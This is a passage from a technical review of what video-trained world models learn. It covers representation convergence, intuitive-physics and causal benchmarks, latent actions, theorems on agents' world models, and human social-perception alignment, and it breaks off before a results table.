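A smaller experiment bears on the earlier prediction that a model given a record of the robot's movements needn't also encode them from the picture. The researchers trained two otherwise identical versions of DIFF, one with the robot's actions as an input and one without. The probe scored 0.26 on the version without actions and −0.32 on the version with them. Doubling the training of the version with actions raised its score only to 0.06. The researchers suggest that this version carried the information through its action input and left it out of its visual code, although they didn't trace the route directly. If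 so, probing only the visual code could greatly underestimate how much information about actions a model contains.

Better probe scores did not reliably lead to better robot performance. In a small test of different prediction targets, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, an existing robot policy, while also training it to predict a frozen encoder's code of the near future. On one set of long tasks with the objects moved to new positions, the policy succeeded 8% of the time without this extra target, 24% with DIFF's code as the target, and 23% with V-JEPA 2's. But scrambled targets gave 15% and an untrained network's code gave 14%, so the content of the code accounts for only part of the gain. A repeat run with DIFF reached 18%, and giving the V-JEPA 2 target five times the weight lowered success to 8%.

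The average success rate across every kind of change and all four sets of tasks was 69.0% with DIFF's code, 67.5% with V-JEPA 2's and 68.7% with neither. V-JEPA 2 had a much higher probe score than DIFF, but the researchers attached the two targets to the policy in different ways, so this isn't a fair comparison between them. The results still show that a probe score can't substitute for testing the robot.

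### The same footage, trained differently

Two models can learn different things from the same recordings, so saying that a model was trained on video only partly describes what it learned. A model that predicts the rest of a clip from its opening can rely heavily on appearance. In a clip of someone picking up a glass in a kitchen, the room, the lighting and the hands look the same throughout, so the model can predict well without separating the action from the blue tiles behind it.

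*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents WATCH, a method that trains a model on pairs of recordings of the same task, often made in different kitchens. The model receives one video with a record of the person's movements, plus the first frame of the other recording, and learns to predict the movements and frames that follow that first frame. The tiles in the first kitchen don't help it predict what the second will look like, but the way a hand approaches a glass may. Park and colleagues built about 11 million pairs from first-person recordings, matching clips by task and by the shape of the movement.

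For comparison, they trained the same underlying video model on the same human footage in the ordinary way, one clip at a time. They then fitted a regression to predict future motion from each model's code, using two kinds of body and testing on a third:

| Model | Correlation on human clips | Correlation on robot clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original video model | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary training on the human footage | 0.15 | 0.25 |
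| WATCH | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Training on human video and movements produced most of the improvement on robot clips, and pairing the clips added a little more. WATCH was also better at matching the same motion across different people and different robots.

The evidence about appearance is less direct. In the examples that Park and colleagues show, the original model's attention spreads over edges and background, while WATCH's concentrates on the hand and the object. They also tested WATCH with substitute demonstrations. One from a different collection of recordings raised its error in predicting movements from 0.0322 to 0.0335, which could be chance. One of a different task raised the error to 0.0367, an increase too large to be chance. Neither test measures how much information about appearance was left in the code. A probe for the identity of the kitchen would show whether WATCH had discarded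 information about the tiles or had only added a better representation of the hand.

The robot results fit either explanation. After further training on a simulated humanoid, the model with no human-video stage succeeded 75% of the time in familiar scenes. Ordinary training on human video raised this to 86%, and WATCH raised it to 92%. With new objects and a new appearance, the figures were 29%, 44% and 73%, so WATCH's pairing helped most where appearance was least reliable. Pairing clips of the same task at random, without matching the movements, gave 32% in the new scenes, so a demonstration of the same task was not enough without matched movements.

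### Whether the codes converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of the same world, so a model that captures either well enough should learn much the same structure. If the hypothesis is right, video-heavy and text-heavy models should become more alike as they improve, and the differences between their representations may not matter in the long run.

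Two codes may have different lengths and unrelated axes, so nobody can compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model places close together. Take n video clips, each with a caption. For clip i, find the k other clips whose codes in the video model are nearest, and call this set A(i). Then find the k captions whose codes in the text model are nearest to clip i's caption, and call the matching set of clips B(i). The similarity score is the average overlap,

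S = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and the two sets for one clip share two members, that clip contributes 0.2. Unrelated codes would score about k/n, or roughly 0.01 with 1,024 clips. The score doesn't show what the models agree about. In a collection of dinners, football matches and car repairs, two models could group the dinners together without either representing where anyone is looking.

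Huh and colleagues found a score of about 0.16 between images and text, but did not settle whether that was high or low. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the test to video, using 121 vision and language models and 1,024 short YouTube clips, each described by ten people. The best score between a still frame and a single caption was about 0.2. With more frames and all ten captions, it approached 0.4. Going from one caption to ten raised scores by 60% on average, so some of the apparent disagreement between vision and language came from captions that described too little of the video.

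VideoMAEv2, which had learned from video without any text, matched text best. However, many video models scored below image models that averaged over frames, so motion does not reliably produce agreement with text. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the score with unlimited frames and captions. It levels off at 0.41 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.37 for the image model DINOv2, which would leave well over half of each item's neighbours different.

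In one test, the language models represented the order of events poorly. Their representation of "a red circle appears after a blue circle" was closest to that of "a blue circle appears after a red circle", which describes the opposite order. It was further from that of "a blue circle appears before a red circle", which means the same as the first sentence. Video models ranked the corresponding clips differently. However, the test used fairly shallow layers, and a language model may compute the order of events in deeper ones.

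Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 items are too few. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other cars near it, so the two models agree because they have few alternatives. With a million items, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make, so their nearest neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

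When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the measure could still detect similarity. The score between vision and language models held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the items within them differently. A smaller test with a video encoder and up to 100,000 clips showed the same pattern.

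On a set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues compared the full ranking of distances between photographs, vision and language models reached 51–58% of the best agreement between two vision models. They also found that in recent language models, better reasoning scores no longer go with a closer match to vision models, contrary to the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

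*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends part of the hypothesis. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the score because some pair will match well by luck. You, Jang and colleagues corrected for this by randomly re-pairing the items hundreds of times, finding the best pair of layers each time, and counting only agreement beyond what this shuffling produced. All 143 video–text model pairs they tested still agreed more than expected by chance. The agreement extended beyond close neighbours to the tree of shortest links that connects the whole collection.

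They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different distances. For images and text, the score fell to 86% of its original value under a lenient rule that removes about 9% of the credit for a 10% difference in distance, to 39% under a rule that removes about 61% for the same difference, and to 6% under a rule so strict that even a 1% difference loses most of the credit. Video and text showed the same decline. The 6% figure partly reflects how strict that last rule is. The trend with model size is more informative. Larger models agreed more about which items belong together, but this trend flattened as the rule on distances tightened.

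Koepke's objection still applies to the image results of You and colleagues, who used 1,024 items. On present evidence, both a video model and a text model will recognise that a scene shows people at dinner. But the two kinds of model seem to organise finer differences differently, such as the difference between a diner who has finished her wine and one who is about to take another sip. Even a perfect score on a collection of assorted clips would not show that both models separate these two diners. A better test would use thousands of clips of people at tables.

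### Whether video makes representations more human

Researchers can also compare a model's representations with human judgements. They might show people three clips at a time, ask which is the odd one out, and combine the answers into a similarity score for each pair of clips. They then rank the pairs by these scores, rank them again by how close the clips are in the model's representation, and correlate the two rankings, a method called representational similarity analysis. Because two groups of people never agree perfectly, their agreement with each other sets a realistic ceiling for the model's agreement with people.

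A model's high correlation with human similarity judgments may come only from broad categories. As *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) points out, a network could separate animals from vehicles as people do without distinguishing one animal from another as they do. A model can also correctly represent details that people ignore when they judge similarity, such as the exact rotation of a gripper.

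Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) make the most direct case for video in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*. They trained a standard image network on video frames, selecting clips so that the mix of objects resembled that in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They report that the network's predictions matched human judgements more closely than those of models built to match them. The network also handled natural changes of view better than one trained on labelled photographs. It was 3 percentage points more accurate on video frames, and 5 points more accurate when the object's appearance was allowed to drift over neighbouring frames.

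This comparison matched architecture and subject matter well, but it also used a new training method and clips chosen by a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Earlier networks trained on less carefully selected video had mostly done worse at analysing scenes than networks trained on photographs, so the selection of clips may explain much of the advantage. The advantage also does not extend to every kind of judgement. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) finds that representations of written captions match people's judgements of social scenes better than pretrained video models do.

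In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of human concepts language models can get from text. They had four chatbot models from 2023 and early 2024 rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting a word is and how much one experiences the thing it names through smell or through movements of the torso. The models matched people's ratings detectably less well than people matched each other in 12 of 28 comparisons on qualities such as emotion and size, 20 of 24 on the senses, and 18 of 20 on movement.

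Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text. They improved on their text-only predecessors most on the scales closest to vision, including how easily people can picture a thing. A scale's closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. The companies had changed much else between versions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that a better language model can close much of the gap without images.

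These ratings are outputs a model gives when prompted, which may differ from what its internal representations contain. Even so, the weakness on movement is consistent with people seldom writing down how their bodies move. Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that such concepts may depend on having a body. Training on passive video and on embodied data could help distinguish these explanations. If the problem is only that text omits movement, training on video of people should fix most of it. If acting is essential, a model trained on recordings that include the actions should do better than one trained on the same recordings without them.

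## Testing for physical and causal knowledge

A probe can show whether a model encodes where a glass is, but an agent also has to know how its actions will affect the glass. That is harder to learn from recordings because the camera may not have captured why the people in them acted as they did.

### A button, a hidden light and a door

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 clips of people standing at a door with a button beside it. The people can see a light that doesn't appear in the video. The light is green in half the clips and red in the rest. People press the button in 90% of the green clips and 10% of the red ones, and the door opens only when someone presses it while the light is green.

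| Light | Clips | Presses | Door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Red | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 450 |

The door opens after 450 of the 500 presses, so the model should learn that a press opens it 90% of the time. That prediction will hold for further clips of the same people. But a robot that can't see the light and presses at random will press on red as often as on green, and the door will open after 50% of its presses. Statisticians write the 90% as P(open | press) and the 50% as P(open | do(press)), where do(press) means something from outside forces the press regardless of the light.

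A million more clips of people with the same habits would only make the 90% figure more precise. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, says more generally that additional passive video broadens coverage but isn't enough to determine hidden states and physical causes.

If the camera could see the light, the model could learn that a press always works on green and never on red. Averaging over the two colours then gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the right answer for the robot. But only 50 clips show a press on red, so the model will be least reliable there. One remedy is to weight each clip by how often someone choosing at random would take the action, divided by how often people took it when the light was that colour. A press on red gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a press on green gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 50 red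 presses then count as 250, and so do the 450 green ones. If nobody had pressed on red, no weighting would help, and the researcher would need new clips.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, train video models with weights of this kind. They also use the training data to estimate whether a planner can trust the model, combining the model's error with how well the data cover the actions being considered. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, decisions that passed this check had a regret (the value lost by not taking the best action) of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for decisions that failed it. The visual quality of the predicted video did not indicate which decisions were good. In one case, a sharp, convincing clip led a simulated arm to make the wrong movement, while a clip with a blurred, ghostly arm led to the best available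 movement.

Robot demonstrations are especially prone to this problem. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a skilled demonstrator chooses actions that suit the scene, so a model can predict the usual outcome while ignoring the action. For example, in footage of good waiters, diners almost always look content after a waiter takes their plate, because good waiters wait until people have finished.

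Hidden causes are less of a problem when a model learns simple physics. When a hand pushes a glass, the video usually shows most of what determines where the glass goes, so watching the push teaches much the same thing as performing it. A model could therefore learn a good deal of physics from passive video and still misjudge what its own actions will achieve.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about solid objects by showing them two scenes that are alike except that one is physically impossible. In the impossible scene, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen lifts. If infants look longer at that scene, researchers infer that it violated an expectation. Tests of video models use prediction error instead of looking time. The model predicts the next few frames from the earlier ones, and its "surprise" is the distance between its prediction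 and what actually follows. The model passes if the impossible video produces more surprise than the possible one, so guessing scores 50%.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues ran such tests on V-JEPA, Meta's latent-prediction model, without training it for the task (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025). It scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A pixel-prediction model, VideoMAEv2, and two chatbot models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly better than untrained networks.

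Scores varied widely between kinds of physical knowledge. On IntPhys, smaller versions of V-JEPA scored about 86% on object permanence, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, they scored 98% on whether an unsupported object should fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks, but they showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to capture precise contacts. A model trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys, and 1,289 hours gave high scores.

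The chatbots took a different test from the video models. Chatbots can't report a prediction error, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. The models also differed in size and training data. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that physics can be learned from video but not from text.

In *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers made the test harder. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible with the brick and impossible without it, so the ball's path alone never gives the answer away. The 1,416 videos are photorealistic, many have a moving camera, and objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests. These are the scores, in per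 cent:

| Model | What it mainly predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Its own code | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Its own code | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | An autoencoder's code | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the old test but did far worse on the new one, where it no longer beat the chatbot. The table also weakens the claim that only latent prediction in LeCun's sense teaches physics, since Cosmos-Predict1, which predicts a code that a decoder can turn back into an image, did nearly as well on the old test as V-JEPA 2. Most of the scores are each model's best from about a dozen settings, so they slightly overstate how well the models perform.

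Newer evidence suggests that the models encode somewhat more than measures of their surprise show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) fitted probes to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. The probes scored between 55% and 68% on each kind of physics, and those fitted to video generators did about as well as those fitted to encoders such as V-JEPA 2. Some of this performance may not reflect knowledge of physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) cautions that a benchmark score alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physical structure from general skill at modelling motion.

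### Two studies of children's video

Infants learn physics from far less video than these models receive, which raises the possibility that models see the wrong kind. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. They then compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2:

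| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours of children's recordings | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mixed | 0.52 |

Training on video from a child's viewpoint made no real difference, and neither did training on over 3,000 times as much video. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data alone may not be enough, and suggest adding records of the learner's own movements. Their result is consistent with that idea but gives it little direct support, since no model in the comparison learned from actions. When every model scores near chance, the test also can't show which data are better. The researchers acknowledge that 472 hours is a small fraction of what a child sees.

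Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) reached a much more hopeful conclusion from similar footage in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained one version of their model on 868 hours of video from 34 children and another on 132 hours from a single child. During training, the model receives one whole frame and 10% of a second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what things look like, so the visible parts of the second are useful mainly for showing how things moved.

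This design lets researchers test the trained model without labels. They shift one small patch of a cup, run the predictor again, and see what else moves in the predicted frame. If the rest of the cup moves and the table doesn't, the model has treated the cup as one object. Aw and colleagues call this approximate causal inference. Because the researchers intervene on the model's input, the test shows only what the model predicts would happen, which could be wrong.

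The physics test shows a hand interacting with one or two objects. It covers whether an object moves as a whole, what happens to a stack when the hand moves the top or bottom object, and whether a push passes from one object to another. The model trained on children's video scored close to 100% in almost every category, and a version trained on a single child's video performed similarly. The standard V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100% in almost every category, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video did not.

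These results are compatible with those of Su and colleagues because the two tests measure different abilities. IntPhys 2 requires a model to remember an object that has gone out of sight, often for seconds. Aw and colleagues' model looks at two frames less than half a second apart and has no such memory. Their test also leaves out object permanence, and its scoring is more lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the unchanged first frame is, and the researchers show the model where the hand ends up. A model can therefore pass by predicting roughly the right movement, whereas in IntPhys 2 it has to detect a single wrong detail in an otherwise ordinary video.

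The training method also matters. Aw and colleagues' model did substantially worse when they trained it on the same footage but hid equal amounts of both frames. They also tried reading out the model's knowledge by matching similar features, as researchers often do with encoders, instead of by shifting patches. Changing either the training or the readout lowered performance on estimating motion, judging depth and finding objects. So a few hundred hours of video can teach a model how visible objects move when a hand pushes them, if both the training and the test suit this kind of knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that video alone teaches a model to keep track of hidden objects in realistic scenes.

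### Running the film backwards

In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested causal knowledge with real footage. They played 1,232 clips of everyday events, physics demonstrations, people and animals forwards and backwards, added the same noise to both versions of each clip, and measured how well 13 video generators could remove it. A larger error means that the clip is less likely under the model. Each model's score, called the Reverse Surprise Index, is the share of clips for which the reversed version produced the larger error.

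A high score might only mean that a model knows which way people usually walk. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.0 Pro sort the clips by whether one event visibly causes another. A hammer breaking a vase counts as causal, while a car cruising along a road doesn't. A model that has learned about causes should score higher on the causal clips than on the others. The difference between the two scores, in percentage points, is the model's Causality Cognition Index.

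| | All clips | Causal clips | Other clips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | −0.3 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.2% | 38.9% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |

LTX-Video-2B was best at telling forwards from backwards but showed no advantage on causal clips, so a model can have the first ability without the second. Wan2.1-14B had the largest causal advantage of any model, at 68% of the human figure. That percentage is misleading because the model's accuracy on causal clips was only 55%, compared with 85% for people. Larger models tended to rank higher overall, and the overall ranking agreed fairly well with people's judgements of which models generate the most plausible causes and effects.

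HunyuanVideo preferred the forward version in 87% of the clips of human actions, which is better than people managed, but in only 26% of the clips of everyday events. A model with a general sense of cause and effect should not prefer the reversed version of about three-quarters of everyday clips, so the scores probably depend a good deal on the footage itself. The causal clips contain about as much motion as the others, but they may show more one-way changes, such as breaking and spilling, which make reversal easier to recognise.

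Xie and colleagues say they test visible cause and effect, and they do not test interventions. Because a door that opens just before someone presses the button would be surprising, the model that learned from the 1,000 door clips could pass their test, but it would still be wrong about the robot.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing interventions in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off another, then deleted, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, and ran the simulation again for each of 2,832 variants. A good video model should change what the intervention affects and leave everything else alone. The nine models they tested did neither reliably. Even in the unaltered scenes, the average overlap between the areas where things moved in the generated videos and the correct areas was only 0.19 on a scale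 from 0 to 1, and 0.04 when the movement also had to happen at the right time. In most of the failures they examined closely, objects changed or vanished or the first event never happened, which are more basic problems than getting causes wrong. The benchmark therefore shows that these generators are poor simulators, but it is weaker evidence about whether they represent causes.

### Recovering actions from silent footage

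*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes latent actions, learned codes that stand in for the actions missing from passive video, as a bridge between prediction and control. An encoder looks at two consecutive frames and compresses them into a short code â. A decoder receives the earlier frame f and the code, and has to produce the later frame f′. Training maximises

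log p(f′ | â, f) − β × (information in the code),

where β sets how strongly training penalises a long or detailed code. Since the decoder already has the earlier frame, the code only needs to contain what changed. Ideally, that is the movement of the hand.

However, many other things change between frames. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simple linear version and found that it behaves like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. If the background varies more than the effects of actions, as camera motion did in the dinner-table example, the code will describe the background. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tests this with moving backgrounds and camera shake, and argues that training in these conditions needs some true action labels.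 *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) notes that a small set of labels, or estimates of how each part of the image moves, can reduce the problem.

Another difficulty in the door example is that the encoder receives the frame after the press, in which the door may already be opening. Its code can then mean "press and the door opens" instead of "press", and a world model given this code will always predict that the door opens. Even a perfect code for the press would leave the light hidden, so the model would still predict 90%.

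For many physical skills, though, latent actions help. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects and used it to train a world model for robots. In a smaller experiment, they compared four ways of using human video before training on a robot's own recordings. They used PSNR, a standard score in decibels, to measure how closely each model's predictions matched real robot footage. An increase of 0.4 decibels means about 9% less squared error in the pixels.

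| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory objects | Household objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| With latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| With recorded hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

On the two tests, latent actions gave 88% and 75% of the improvement that recorded hand movements gave. Video without actions gave part of that improvement on one test and none on the other. The differences are small in absolute terms. All four models started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, which had already learned from a great deal of video, so the result concerns only the value of additional human footage.

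Gao and colleagues also observe that most robot recordings show experts succeeding, which leaves models unresponsive to actions an expert wouldn't take. They built a test from such actions, including patting a toy and reaching for an object but missing it. Pretraining on their full mixture of human video with latent actions raised the score from 20.47 to 20.85. Without any human video, changing how the model receives the robot's actions raised it from 19.45 to 20.78. A difference in how models receive actions could therefore outweigh the effect of the training data.

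### What a capable agent must encode

The evidence so far concerns what models happen to learn. Two theorems from Google DeepMind address what an agent must have learned if it performs well, regardless of its training data or design.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment if the agent does well under every mixture of interventions on that environment, such as fixing or shifting a variable's value. The reconstructed model is exact when the agent's decisions are optimal, and when they fall slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

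A simplified version of the argument uses the door. This time someone else presses the button regardless of the light, and the robot decides only whether to bet that the door will open. The bet is worth taking if the chance exceeds 75%. The researcher also announces that, with probability q, a mechanic will force the door open anyway. The door's chance of opening is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.5,

which passes 75% when q passes 0.5. A robot that relied on the 90% from the clips would bet even with q at zero, and lose. The value of q at which a successful robot starts to bet therefore reveals what probability it has encoded for do(press).

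The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which is why the robot bets here instead of pressing. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the agent must respond correctly to a very large set of interventions. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a cause makes no difference to the expected score. It covers only the variables that influence the agent's score, so a robot scored on plates reaching the dishwasher doesn't need a causal model of what disappoints diners.

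Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the assumption that decisions have no effect. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to it and each reachable from any other, under rules that don't change. Researchers give it goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, with

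|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the light changes at random between presses, the robot's press opens the door with probability p = 0.5. For an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1), the error is at most about 0.11 with goals of up to 51 steps and at most about 0.03 with goals of up to 501 steps. Both errors are too small for the agent's behaviour to be based on the 90% from the clips. The bound is uninformative for an agent that pursues only single-step goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

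The researchers also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. An agent may know exactly how its actions change a room without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. It needs to know which caused which only if someone later alters one of them separately.

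If a text-trained robot and a video-trained robot were equally capable in the sense of these theorems, both would have to encode roughly the same consequences of their actions. The training data could still determine how much practice each robot needs to reach that level, and in which situations it does. Two very capable robots may also disagree about rare events, such as how often a nudged glass falls, because the permitted error can be larger than the event's probability p when p is small. The theorems concern the knowledge contained in an agent's behaviour, so they don't establish whether the agent uses that knowledge to plan or how it represents it internally. They also take the agent's goals as given.

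### Learning from other people's experiments

The door clips mislead the robot because people looked at the light before they pressed. If the clips had shown people who couldn't see the light and pressed just to find out what the button did, the door would have opened after half their presses, and passive video would have given the right answer. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a learner can even learn the strategy of experimenting from watching others, and then use it on problems the recordings never covered.

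One experiment used five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. An agent learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test episodes. During the test, the agent experimented, discovered the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

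In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

This is a good answer to the claim that passive data can teach only correlations, but it depends on two conditions that are often not met with ordinary video. First, the agent must be able to intervene after training, as a robot can, because further experiments showed that observing alone was not enough. Second, the recordings must list the expert's actions, as they did here. With video that lacks action labels, a model would have to infer the actions, with all the difficulties of latent actions. However, Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network inferred causal relations from data that included interventions but did not label them.

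Video of people who already know what they are doing contains few experiments. Footage of toddlers, repairs and failed attempts contains many more. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* calls for similar robot data, with failed actions and several actions tried from the same starting point. A robot that had learned to press the button repeatedly and check the door each time would soon correct the 90% estimate. After 20 presses it would have seen the door open about 10 times, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 90%.

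Text can also supply causal information that video lacks. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, agents learned from data in which the possible causes always occurred together, so observation alone couldn't separate them. Agents that also learned to predict written explanations still generalised correctly. A large language model trained only to predict text could likewise apply an experimental strategy to new cases after reading a few worked examples with explanations. A model would learn more about the door from one line in a manual, stating that the button works only when the light is green, than from any number of clips with the light out of view. A text-heavy model may therefore start with better causal knowledge of things people explain in writing, and a video-heavy model with better knowledge of things they rarely explain, such as how far a glass slides when someone tugs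 the tablecloth.

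## Testing what the model knows about people

People write a great deal about what they want and think, but much less about how they move their hands. Depending on its training data, a model could therefore represent some aspects of people accurately and others poorly. For the robot at the dinner table, four aspects matter: how the diner moves, what she is trying to do, what she believes and what she values. The robot might predict the path of her hand to the nearest centimetre without inferring that she is reaching for her glass to drink from it. It might infer her goal but miss her mistaken belief that the glass is hers, after her neighbour has swapped their glasses. It could also get all of this right and still fail to infer that she would rather linger over her wine than have a clean table.

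### What each kind of recording reveals

Roughly, the main kinds of training data compare as follows:

| | Movement | Aim | Belief | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent video | Visible | Often clear from gaze and reach | Clear mainly when someone acts on a mistake | Only through many choices |
| Video with speech | Visible | Often clear, sometimes stated | Sometimes stated, or audible in the tone of voice | Sometimes stated |
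| First-person video | Hands and head only | Often clear from what the hands do | Limited by what the wearer has seen | Only through many choices |
| Text | Seldom described in detail | Often stated | Often stated | Often stated and debated |

First-person video doesn't show the camera wearer's face, but it shows roughly what the wearer has and hasn't seen. For example, someone who didn't see two glasses being swapped usually won't know that they were.

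Beliefs and values are hard to learn from silent video because different combinations of them can produce the same action. Suppose the diner leaves her wine untouched. Let b be the probability she gives to the wine being good and v the pleasure she would get from good wine, with the unpleasantness of spoiled wine set at 1. She drinks if b × v is greater than 1 − b. A diner who is nearly sure the wine is good (b = 0.9) but hardly likes wine (v = 0.1) leaves it, because 0.09 is less than 0.1. A diner who loves wine (v = 3) but suspects this bottle is corked (b = 0.2) also leaves it, because 0.6 is less than 0.8. Footage of other dinners would help, since the second diner usually drinks, but a single remark about the cork, spoken or written, would be enough to tell the two diners apart.

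*SOCIAL GENOME* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people rely on different kinds of evidence to understand social interactions. Annotators answered 1,486 questions about one-minute videos of people interacting and wrote down each step of their reasoning. They cited something visible in 44% of the steps, spoken words in 27% and tone of voice in 17%, so words and tone together supplied as much of the evidence as the picture did. In 51% of the steps, they also used knowledge from outside the video, such as what a high five means. A model trained on silent video would have to learn such conventions from how people react to them.

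### Judging which scenes are alike

The best evidence about models trained on video without text comes from *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, in which Kathy Garcia and Leyla Isik compared models with human judgements of social scenes. They showed 245 people, mostly students in the United States, sets of three clips from a collection of 250. Each clip lasted three seconds and showed two people interacting. The participants had to focus on what the people in the clips were doing and pick the odd clip out, which gave 49,484 judgements.

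The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare these judgements with the distances in each model's code. Their score is the squared rank correlation on 50 clips that they had kept out of all training, and people's agreement with one another puts the ceiling at 0.213. Sentence encoders, which turn text into a code, received one-sentence captions that other people had written for the clips. The last column gives the scores after further training on the human judgements:

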